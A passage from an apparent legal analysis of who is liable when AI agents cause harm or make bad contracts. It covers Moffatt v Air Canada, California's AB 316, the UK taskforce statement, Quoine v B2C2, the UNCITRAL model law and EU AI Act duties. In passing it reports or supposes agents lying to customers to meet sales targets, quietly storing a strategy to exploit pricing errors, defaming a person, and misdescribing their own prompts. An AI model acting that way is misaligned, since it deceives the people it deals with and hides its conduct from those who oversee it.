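Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that he reasonably relied on it, and that this caused him a loss. Air Canada owed the duty because it was selling a service to a consumer. On carelessness, Rivers reasoned that the airline had not explained why its web page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another. The chatbot was "still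 just a part of Air Canada's website", and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

He awarded C$650.88, which he calculated as the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The fares and taxes he lists give a difference of C$670.88, but he made errors of C$10 in each of two additions.

The decision carries little weight as precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. In a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". Rivers held no oral hearing, and neither side appears to have had a lawyer. Air Canada gave him no information about the nature of its chatbot and no copy of the contract terms it relied on. A better-prepared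 defendant could have provided both, along with records of how it tested the chatbot.

Nobody established who or what wrote the chatbot's wrong answer. Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a simple program may have displayed text an employee had written. If so, blaming the chatbot would have overstated its autonomy. Rivers did not need to find out, because the airline was liable for its website either way.

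### What California's law rules out

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that the bill would codify what Rivers had called "obvious". The bill passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code.

Paragraph (a) defines AI as a machine-based system that varies in autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The Assembly committee took this to cover everything from search engines to the most advanced models. A program that only displays fixed answers might fall outside the definition, but its owner could hardly argue that it had acted autonomously.

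Paragraph (b) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm" the plaintiff alleges. This covers the model's developer and the shop that uses it. It is less clear whether it covers a consultant who rewrites the shop's system prompt but never uses the agent, because the section does not define "modified". If editing a prompt does not count as modifying the AI, the consultant might still be free to blame the agent.

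Paragraph (c) preserves a defendant's other affirmative defences, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A shop could still argue that a faulty heater caused a fire, or that the model's developer ignored a known defect.

The Senate added paragraph (c) on 2 September 2025, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that judges might otherwise exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation or another party's fault. TechNet had also warned of frivolous lawsuits and strict liability (liability without proof of fault). The Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, wrote to the governor that the Senate's amendments had removed the opposition.

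Supporters argued that whoever profits from AI should answer for the harm it causes. The Organization for Social Media Safety, the other sponsor, did not want to wait decades while technology companies tested the autonomy defence in court. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy stressed that the bill changed little, since plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their case.

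That modesty is also a reason to doubt that the law has much effect. The Assembly committee called the defence "theoretical", found no sign that anyone had used it in California and thought it unlikely to succeed, but the law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have tried it. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), thought removing a defence might encourage more people to sue and help more of them win, but it was assessing a version of the bill without paragraph (c).

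The amendment partly undid the bill's original aim. In May 2025 the Assembly committee quoted another committee's view that defendants might argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". Paragraph (c) now lets defendants offer evidence for a very similar argument. A firm may not argue that it isn't liable because the agent acted by itself, but it may argue that no reasonable firm could have foreseen what the agent did. The permitted argument is harder to make, because the firm has to show what it knew and what it tested. With a very unpredictable agent, though, much of the evidence would be the same for both arguments.

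### A secret edit in a Californian court

Suppose the invented shop sells heaters, and an employee secretly adds a line to the system prompt telling the agent to reassure customers who report overheating instead of offering a refund. A customer reports a hot plug. The agent tells her the heater is safe, and that night the heater starts a fire.

The shop is not allowed to argue that the agent caused the fire autonomously, which would be false anyway. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen such an answer, and cite good test results from the month before the edit. The customer may have no reply unless she knows about the edit. If she obtains it, she can show that an employee created the risk, and a replay test could measure how much more often the agent gave false reassurance with the new line.

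The edit would also matter for intent. To win punitive damages in California, she would need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Against a company, she would generally also have to connect that conduct to an officer, director or managing agent. She would need the messages or approvals that show who asked for the line, because its text alone would not be enough.

It could also change how much the shop pays if the shop blames the model's developer. In a California negligence case, a defendant can owe all of the victim's economic losses but only its own percentage of noneconomic losses, such as pain and suffering. Say the customer has $30,000 of economic losses and $70,000 of noneconomic losses, and jurors who don't know about the edit assign 40% of the fault to the developer and the rest to the shop. The shop owes at most $30,000 + 0.60 × $70,000 = $72,000. If the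 jurors learn of the edit and assign the developer only 5%, the shop owes up to $96,500. The customer could recover the remainder only by suing the developer too.

American plaintiffs get internal documents through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. But a judge can dismiss a claim before discovery if the plaintiff alleges too few facts, and someone harmed by a secret edit may have few to allege. Robby Starbuck's libel suit against Google shows one way around this problem. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Starbuck accuses Google of deliberately building bias against him into its model, an accusation he got from the chatbot itself. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the theory before discovery because she thought it was too early to rule out that Google's AI "can review and understand its own programming".

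Grok's contradictory accounts of its own prompts show how weak such evidence is. Adams's caution is still reasonable at this stage, because discovery would let both sides argue from Google's records instead. However, a company could face expensive discovery whenever its model generates a false confession.

Starbuck's case does not involve AB 316. No reported ruling appears to have applied the section yet, but the law is less than a year old.

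### The English approach

England has no equivalent of AB 316, but on 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how existing private law applies to harm from AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it. The statement does not bind judges, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects them to consider it in such cases (*AI and liability*, 2026).

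The taskforce starts from the fact that AI has no legal personality and so cannot be liable. Companies that build and use AI will mostly settle by contract who bears a loss. Where there is no contract, negligence law usually applies, with its ordinary tests of duty, breach, causation and foreseeability. If nobody was at fault, the victim generally bears the loss. Strict liability for defective products is a narrow exception, because in English law it probably covers AI only when the AI is part of a physical product.

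The autonomy defence would usually fail under these rules. *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Freshfields, 2026) quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The barrister Anirudh Mandagere explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) that the taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child. If an adult's carelessness lets a child cause harm, even a deliberate act by the child usually does not break the chain of causation.

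An adult wrongdoer's choice often breaks the chain of causation. The taskforce gives the example of a knife manufacturer, which is not generally liable when a criminal stabs someone. By the same reasoning, a developer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of its AI unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer should have prevented the misuse. A developer may therefore be better off if a deployer's employee secretly rewrote the agent's instructions than if the agent made the harmful decision itself. This gives developers a reason to look for hidden edits that deployers have a reason not to disclose.

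Air Canada's main argument against Moffatt would probably fail in England too. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce expects courts to treat a chatbot's output on a business's website as a statement by or on behalf of that business. But Enyo Law, in *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), cautions that no English court has yet decided whether an AI can make a statement on someone's behalf.

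Carelessness could be harder to prove under the taskforce's approach than it was in British Columbia. Rivers inferred it largely from the contradiction between the chatbot's answer and the web page. The taskforce would look for careless decisions in design, testing and deployment, and customers rarely have evidence of those.

### Where a hidden edit falls in English law

The taskforce's draft, published in January, deals mainly with people who did not set out to cause harm. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (Henderson Chambers, 2026) explains that English law already gives victims remedies against deliberate wrongdoers, and that using AI as the tool would rarely change the analysis.

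But an employee can edit a prompt deliberately without intending any harm. The employee who told the invented shop's agent to refuse refunds unless customers asked twice meant to save money, and may have thought the rule was fair. The kind of claim depends on what the employee expected the agent to do.

| Edit | Likely claim | What the claimant must show about the people involved |
|---|---|---|
| A hasty line that causes wrong answers | Negligence or negligent misrepresentation | They failed to take reasonable care in writing, testing or approving it |
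| An instruction to call an unsafe heater safe | Deceit | They knew the statement was false or did not care, and intended customers to believe it |
| A target such as "maximise sales", which the agent meets by lying | Negligence, or deceit if someone was reckless | They should have foreseen the lies, or did not care whether the agent told the truth |
| A true and reasonable instruction that the agent misapplies | Negligence, if any | They should have foreseen or caught the error |

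Deceit is normally hard to prove against a company whose chatbot makes something up, because the claim depends on a human state of mind. The taskforce requires enough human involvement in the "parameters, objectives or deployment" of the AI's communication, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains, but nobody needs to have read the particular false answer. An instruction to call a dangerous heater safe would easily meet that requirement. The sales target is a harder case because it leaves the agent to decide whether to lie, as the profit dial did in the die-roll experiments. An English claimant would have to show that whoever set such a target at least did not care whether the agent lied, since negligence alone is not deceit.

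An employer cannot be vicariously liable for an AI, because vicarious liability means answering for another person's wrong. Tom Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who acts wrongfully while using AI. Finding the employee behind a secret edit would therefore give the claimant a case against the firm that she would not have if the agent had acted alone.

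The firm could respond by disowning the employee, as xAI did twice with Grok's prompts. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who leaked colleagues' payroll data out of a grudge, because he was not doing his job at the time. The same rule might cover an employee who sabotaged an agent out of spite. The firm would find it much harder to disown an employee who edited the agent to reduce refund costs, even if nobody had authorised the edit. The firm might also be liable for its own carelessness in letting one person change the prompt unchecked.

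A firm keeps some duties no matter who made the mistake. An English hospital cannot avoid liability to a patient by blaming a supplier's faulty diagnostic tool, because the law does not let it delegate its duty to keep patients safe. Employers owe their staff a similar duty to provide a safe system of work. In these cases, a claimant may not need to know whether an employee, a supplier or the AI was responsible.

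The replay test can help a claimant prove causation. The claimant must usually show that, more likely than not, the loss would not have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce suggests using simulations to compare different inputs or guardrails. In the shop's refund test, at least 75 of the 85 refusals were due to the edit. Without other information, a refused customer could put the chance that the edit caused her refusal at 88% or more, well above the 50% threshold.

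If the edit had reduced grants only from 90 to 85, that chance could be as low as 5 in 15, or 33%, and she might lose even though the edit harmed some customers. Judges are also wary of deciding an individual case on statistics alone, so she would do better to replay her own request.

If the shop has overwritten the old prompt, an English court can sometimes make allowance for the missing evidence. Where a defendant's breach of duty has made something hard to prove, a judge can view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. Mandagere gives the taskforce's example of a developer that should have recorded certain inputs but did not. However, nobody has yet established that an ordinary shop owes its customers a duty to keep old prompts. Rivers did something similar for Moffatt when he accepted C$380 as the bereavement fare because Air Canada knew the real fare but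 had produced no evidence of it.

A claimant may also face several careless parties, such as a shop that wrote a bad prompt and a developer that released a bad update. If no single contribution was necessary or sufficient for the harm, a court can instead ask whether each party "materially contributed" to it. Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce sees no reason in principle why this rule could not apply to AI. A claimant could not use the rule against an agent that added to the harm by itself, because the agent is not a legal person and cannot breach a duty.

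### Whether autonomous agents leave a responsibility gap

AB 316 and the English statement both rest on the assumption that a court can usually find a responsible person behind an AI's act. The philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned this in 2004, when he described a "responsibility gap". He argued that people are normally responsible for what they can control, but that the makers and users of a machine that learns cannot fully predict or control what it will do. If they are therefore not responsible, and the machine cannot be, then nobody is responsible for what it does.

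The taskforce's own exceptions lend support to the legal version of the argument. A deployer is liable for an agent's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The agent cannot be sued and nobody is vicariously liable for it, so when a careful firm's agent does something unforeseeable, a blameless victim bears the loss. The taskforce acknowledges that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the law further. The Assembly committee likewise expected that AI would one day do some things that its owner did not want and that could not be traced to a human design choice.

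Critics of the gap reply that people can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing the exact outcome. A firm that gives an unpredictable agent access to customers and money has chosen to accept that unpredictability. Negligence law generally requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. MJ Rathbun's operator may not have expected an attack on Scott Shambaugh, but anyone who lets an agent publish without review can foresee that it might defame someone. Each widely reported incident also makes similar ones easier to foresee. On this view, greater autonomy can increase liability. Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, reads the English statement to mean that this is true for developers.

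The critics have the stronger argument about most of today's agents, whose common failures are well known. Their argument is weaker when an agent fails in a new way that careful testing would have missed. Legislators could have the victim compensated in such a case by making deployers strictly liable, or by treating an agent's wrongs like an employee's, as some legal scholars propose. Compensation under either rule wouldn't establish that anyone deserved blame, so someone who believes there is a moral gap could accept the rule and still hold that view.

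Making the AI itself a legal person would be riskier. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns against ideas that let companies profit from AI and then avoid liability for its harms. In July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal. A defendant in California might then blame such a firm as another "entity" at fault under paragraph (c). If the firm had no money or insurance, the victim could win against it and still collect nothing.

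The dispute also presupposes that the agent made the decision. If MJ Rathbun's operator secretly ordered the attack, the operator is responsible in the ordinary way and there is no responsibility gap. Shambaugh would be unable to prove the order only because the operator deleted the records.

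## Quoine v B2C2 and the UN model law: whose act an automated contract is

A firm whose agent makes a bad bargain may want to cancel the deal, even if nobody has suffered harm that would support a negligence claim. A court then has to decide whether a contract stands when no person on either side agreed to its terms. The best-known decision is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), in which trading programs made a series of sales at roughly 250 times the market price.

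### Thirteen trades overnight

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market-maker, meaning it constantly offered to buy and sell to keep trading active. Quoine's Quoter Program based these offers on prices from other exchanges.

B2C2, an English firm, traded on the exchange with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen gave it a fallback or "deep price" of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, to use when there were too few orders to calculate from. He had started with a much higher figure and lowered it twice. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin for one ether.

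On 13 April Quoine's staff changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders for the two currencies. By 19 April so few of the existing orders remained that the exchange's software classified two customers, the trading firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, as unable to repay ether they had borrowed. The software automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available. By then B2C2's software had switched to its deep price, and its offers were the cheapest left.

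The programs completed 13 trades. B2C2 gave up about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, and received about 3,093 bitcoin. The next day Quoine's chief technical officer, with Pulsar's strong encouragement, cancelled the trades and had the payments reversed. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible", and B2C2 sued.

### Why the programmer's knowledge counted

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side did not know of the mistake but ought to have, and behaved unconscionably. This defence was difficult for Quoine because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

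Four of the five judges solved this by treating Boonen's knowledge of a possible mistake as B2C2's. They did so because his software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so it could do only what he had programmed it to do. The majority refused to consider what the traders would have agreed face to face, because the traders had chosen to trade without meeting.

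The majority considered the programmer's knowledge from the time he wrote the program until each contract was made. If only his knowledge at the time of programming counted, someone who later discovered another trader's mistake could profit by leaving the program running. For the same reason, the majority included the knowledge of anyone "running the algorithm".

Boonen's edits thus became evidence. He had changed B2C2's code on 13 April, the day Quoine's password change failed, so he could have seemed to be trying to exploit the failure. The trial judge accepted that he knew nothing about the failure. The judge also found that Boonen had chosen the deep price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2, and had thought a trade at that price unlikely. At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority held that the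 email showed only what he knew afterwards, and that someone who had planned to exploit such a failure would not have reacted that way.

The majority did not need to decide what Boonen knew in order to reject the main form of the defence, because it had already held that Pulsar and Tomita were mistaken about how the exchange would operate rather than about a term of the contracts. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, with damages to be assessed later.

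Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He objected that the majority's approach required Boonen either to have foreseen these particular trades or to have believed that any trade at his deep price must be a mistake. Mance would instead have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen's email showed the answer, since he had blamed a breakdown as soon as he saw the trades. Mance wrote, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have protected any innocent third party who had since acquired the bitcoin. The majority replied that the traders had given up the chance to review each deal, and that a court should not restore it afterwards.

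### From a fixed program to an agent with several editors

The majority's rule covers deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop as machines took over more human decisions, particularly where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". A language model can respond differently to the same request, and often nobody has chosen the price it offers. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that several people may also have shaped its behaviour, from the model's trainer to the user.

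Suppose the shop sells heaters to hotels for $40 each. An employee means to offer 10% off but types "sell at 10% of list price" into the system prompt. An hour later the shop's agent sells 500 heaters to a hotel group's buying agent at $4 each. The shop receives $2,000 instead of the $18,000 it intended.

This shop has a stronger claim of mistake than Pulsar had, because the error concerns the price itself. The trial judge in *Quoine* looked for a mistake about the terms on which the computer "was programmed to form" a contract, and the mistyped line seems to be such a mistake. The shop would have to show that the employee did not mean to charge $4. Firms in most of the earlier cases had reasons not to disclose edits, but this shop would want to produce the edit, along with any message showing what the employee had meant to type.

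The shop must also prove what the hotel group knew, which depends on the instructions its staff gave their agent. If they wrote "buy heaters below $38" months earlier, they had no particular mistake in mind, and the sale would probably stand. If they wrote "when a price looks like an error, buy before the seller notices", they intended to exploit this kind of mistake, and the majority did not require a programmer to predict its details. An employee's knowledge would also count if they saw the $4 offer, realised it was an error and let the agent continue, because knowledge gained at any time before the contract is made is relevant.

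Cases are harder when no single person knows all the relevant facts. One hotel employee might tell the agent to accept any low price, while another hears that the shop's prices are wrong but doesn't know the agent is buying. The judgment contains no rule for combining what they know, because only Boonen's knowledge mattered at B2C2. Or the agent might notice that suppliers sometimes misprice goods and save a note in its memory to buy quickly when they do. If nobody reads the note, the hotel group profits from a strategy that no human knows about.

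The majority quoted two academic critics, Low and Mik, who had warned that a firm could escape the law of mistake by leaving its contracts to a program. The majority could answer them because Boonen's intentions governed everything his program did. That answer is much weaker for an agent that develops its own strategy. Mance's test would work better there, because a court could ask whether any reasonable buyer would have recognised $4 as an error, and would not first have to find out who wrote what. But the test would create uncertainty, because a firm that regrets a deal has an incentive to call it a malfunction.

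A replay test would show the effect of the hotel group's instructions, but only part of what its staff knew. With B2C2's software, one run with the deep price and one without, on the same inputs, would have been enough. With an agent, the test might show that an instruction to "get the best deal" leads it to exploit obvious errors in 30 of 100 runs. If the staff had seen those results before the sale, the shop could argue that they knew of the tendency and accepted it. A test first run after the sale would be little evidence of their state of mind.

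### What the UN model law attributes to the deployer

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. This one applies to the use of automated systems to make or perform contracts. Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can act without a person having to check its actions or step in. The system may be deterministic or not, so the definition covers both Boonen's software and a language-model agent. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its official guide that the drafters avoided the word "decision" in the rules on validity because it might imply that these systems have a will of their own.

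Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise the law attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The court does not have to establish what anyone was thinking, and an unexpected result is not in itself a reason to deny attribution.

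The $4 offer is therefore the shop's act, whether an employee mistyped the discount, a colleague set the price on purpose or the model misread a sound instruction. The hotel group can establish this without seeing the prompt. But attributing the offer to the shop does not settle whether it must deliver the heaters, because Article 7 leaves the legal consequences to other rules. Once the shop argues that the price was a mistake, the court has to ask who changed the agent and what each side knew.

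Article 8 is an optional rule for such disputes. It prevents a party from relying on an action by the other side's automated system if the other side "could not reasonably have expected the action" and the party knew, or should have known, that the other side did not expect it. In the heater example, the result would depend on why the agent charged $4.

| Why the agent charged $4 | Could the shop reasonably have expected it? | If the hotel group had no reason to suspect an error | If the hotel group knew or should have known |
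|---|---|---|---|
| The model misread an instruction that had worked for months | Probably not | The sale stands | The hotel group cannot rely on the sale |
| An employee mistyped the discount an hour earlier | Open to argument | The sale stands | Depends on whether the shop should have caught the error |
| An employee chose $4 to clear stock and told no one | Probably, if the employee's knowledge counts as the shop's | The sale stands | The sale probably stands |

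In the second case, the shop can point out that the guide lists programming errors among the problems Article 8 covers. The hotel group can reply that the test is objective, and that a reasonable shop would have read its own prompt or tried a test sale. A recent edit by the shop's staff could therefore weaken its case under Article 8. The shop might do better under the ordinary law of mistake, which the article preserves. In Singapore, carelessness does not automatically prevent a mistaken party from getting relief.

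The third case exposes a gap in Article 8, which does not specify whose expectations count within a firm. If only the manager's counted, the shop could escape an employee's deliberate price cut by showing that nobody had told the manager. Counting the employee's knowledge as the shop's would prevent this. If the employee had no authority to set prices, the ordinary law of agency might still help the shop, since Article 7 does not displace it.

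Article 8 also leaves much of the disagreement in *Quoine* unresolved. When two agents make a deal with nobody watching, what the hotel group "should have known" could mean what its staff should have anticipated when they set up the agent, or what they would have realised if they had seen the offer. The first reading is close to the majority's approach and the second to Mance's. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on state of mind that would have allowed a party's intentions to be inferred from a system's design and the circumstances in which the party started using it. It left the matter to judges because legal systems and circumstances vary so much.

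Under either reading, each side may need the other's records to win. Article 9 gives neither side a right to those records. It only preserves other laws that require firms to disclose information about an automated system or penalise them for disclosing false or incomplete information. The drafters considered adding a disclosure duty but rejected it, partly to avoid separate rules for contracts made with and without human involvement. Their examples of useful information include the deployer's identity, operation logs and reports of malfunctions. If an operation log does not record changes to the prompt, it might show that the agent offered $4 but not the edit that caused the offer.

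### Which countries have enacted it

No enactment of the model law is confirmed. UNCITRAL's overview of which countries have enacted its model laws, dated 26 May (UNCITRAL, 2025), has no column for this one, so it does not settle the question. In September 2025 the Commonwealth adopted a model law on digital trade to help its members take up several of UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one. *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, notes that Canada has adopted none of UNCITRAL's model laws on electronic commerce since the first, from 1996. That first law now has counterparts in more than 100 jurisdictions, so slow early adoption need not mean that the new one will fail.

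### Allocating the risk by contract

Firms can write similar rules into their own contracts without waiting for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) propose such terms in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, which they drafted for the European Law Institute (ELI) in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the institute's governing bodies have not approved. The terms bind only the parties that agree to them, and they cover deals between businesses, so they would not help a consumer such as Jake Moffatt.

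Under the first term, each party must keep its system's settings within the limits stated in the contract, and warrants that it has done so. If the shop and the hotel group had agreed on a price range of $30 to $40, the mistyped line would have put the shop in breach, regardless of who typed it or what they meant.

Another term makes each party bear the legal effects of what its own system does, with optional exceptions for an "unexpected outcome". The draft offers three definitions of that phrase, and whether the mistyped discount qualifies depends on which one is used.

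| An outcome is unexpected if it | Applied to the $4 sale | Does the edit matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Unexpected, because $4 is below the agreed range | No |
| Is not one the parties could reasonably expect | Probably unexpected | Perhaps, as evidence of what was reasonable |
| Departs from the settings a party chose in accordance with the contract | Unclear, because the agent obeyed a setting that itself broke the contract | Yes |

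The first definition is the easiest to apply, since a court only has to compare the price with the contract. Used alone, it would let the shop escape responsibility for its own careless edit, even if the hotel group did not know anything was wrong. Article 8 would not allow that, because it also requires the other party to have known or had reason to know. Combining the definition with the duty to keep settings within the agreed limits would be fairer. The shop could then avoid selling at $4 but might have to compensate the hotel group for losses caused by its breach. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner warn that the definition and the duty must be consistent.

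The exceptions also differ in how a party can use them. One lets the shop object promptly but releases it only if both parties agree, which gives little protection when the hotel group wants to keep its bargain. Another lets the shop accept or reject an unexpected deal, with prompt notice either way, so it could keep the agent's errors that favour it and reject the costly ones. A third binds the shop unless it promptly gives notice that it rejects the deal. For a firm whose agent trades overnight, the effect of these exceptions would depend on what counts as prompt and how soon someone checks the orders in the morning.

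The parties can also list the systems each may use. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer a version in which a party that uses an unlisted system still bears the effects of the system's actions, must cover the other party's resulting losses, and may lose the right to plead that the outcome was unexpected. This would cover a shop that replaced its agent's model just before a deal, provided the list named the model, but it would cover a new line in the system prompt only if the contract described the configuration in that much detail.

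Quoine had tried to shift the same risk to its customers. Four weeks before the trades, it posted a risk statement on its website reserving the right to cancel transactions based on an "aberrant value". The Singapore Court of Appeal held that this clause was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given its users enough notice.

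## European Union rules and proposals on what must be disclosed and recorded

UNCITRAL's drafters decided against a duty to disclose information about automated systems. The European Union (EU) has adopted several such duties, though some do not apply yet and none specifically mentions edits to a system prompt. Whether a hidden edit is discovered depends on what each rule requires firms to record and who may ask to see those records.

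### Which duties apply in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or the AI Act, imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that screens job applicants, helps decide whom to dismiss or assesses people's credit. The Act distinguishes the deployer from the provider, which develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider need not have trained the underlying model, so a shop that builds a refund agent on another company's model can be both provider and deployer.

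Most of the Act's rules took effect on 2 August 2026, along with regulators' enforcement powers, according to the European Commission (2026). But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

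A system already on the market when the rules for it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless public authorities use it. An employer could therefore adopt a hiring agent in November 2027 and run it for years without the required logs. It is unclear whether a one-line edit to the prompt would count as a significant change. If it did, an employee's edit could end the exemption without the employer knowing.

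| AI Act rule | In force in December 2026? | Systems covered | Who might learn of a hidden edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a person is dealing with AI (Article 50) | Yes | Most AI that deals directly with people | Nobody |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | No | High-risk | Regulators, if the logs include edits |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | No | High-risk | Perhaps the overseer |
| Becoming a provider by modifying a system (Article 25) | No | High-risk | Regulators, through the new provider's documents |
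| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Not in practice | High-risk uses such as hiring | The person affected, in outline |
| Investigations by the EU's AI Office (Article 75a) | Yes | Mainly systems built by the model's own developer or into the largest online platforms | The AI Office |

### The notice that a customer is dealing with AI

Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this requirement to agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things. These agents should disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including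 complaints handling. Agents must also identify themselves as AI whenever someone asks about their nature.

A customer of the invented shop would therefore read that she was chatting with an AI system acting for the shop, but would learn nothing about the instruction not to offer refunds unless customers ask twice. The notice could even mislead her by giving her more reason to think the AI judged her claim.

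The notice is more useful when an agent's autonomy is understated. A firm cannot drop it merely because staff could step in or check the agent's replies. The European Commission exempts only replies "properly reviewed and sent" by people who are the customer's main contacts. Employees who click "send" without reading the reply would not meet that standard.

Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The requirement has applied to new systems since August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. A mark on a Moltbook post would show that a model generated the text, but not whether a person told it what to write.

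Naming the person behind an agent would have mattered more in the MJ Rathbun case. But the Act exempts individuals who deploy AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, an exemption that may cover the operator's "social experiment". The duty to build in the disclosure would fall on whoever provided the agent software. Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems but not to open-source components that are not AI systems in themselves. OpenClaw's developers could argue that their program is only a component until an operator connects it to a model.

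### Logs, overseers and modified systems

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including those that help identify risks or a "substantial modification" of the system. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not list prompt edits among the events that logs must record. A log might therefore show that a hiring agent rejected an applicant at 10:42 but not that an employee had changed the agent's criteria at 9:40. A regulator could argue that the article covers prompt edits indirectly, because an edit may amount to a substantial modification. The article requires logs to name people only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, and those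 logs must name the people who verify a match, not those who configure the system.

Edits by the provider should be better recorded, because the provider must describe the relevant changes it makes over the system's life in its technical documentation and keep that documentation for ten years. Deployers have no matching duty, although they are the most likely to rewrite an agent's instructions after it goes into use. Six months is also short for a legal dispute. A tribunal ruled on Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada 15 months after he used the airline's chatbot.

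Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them, override their output and stop them. Overseers must be able to stay aware of their own automation bias, and the deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A good overseer might notice that a hiring agent's rejections had doubled overnight. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires the deployer to tell the overseer about an edit to the agent's configuration or to record how long each approval took.

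Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer becomes a provider, with much heavier duties, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

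Suppose an employer buys a hiring agent that has a box for the employer's own criteria. If an employee types "reject anyone with a year out of work", the provider probably foresaw such edits, so the employer remains a deployer. But if a manager at the invented shop tells the refund agent to start ranking job applicants, this instruction gives the agent a high-risk purpose and makes the shop a provider. Once the high-risk rules apply, the shop would have to assess and document the system before using it for this. If the manager had told nobody, the owners would not know that the shop was breaking the law.

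The European Union's Omnibus spells out that the original provider in this situation must give the new one technical documentation, warn it of known failures and allow it access for testing, which could make a replay test possible. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one, so many providers will have good reason to say so in their terms.

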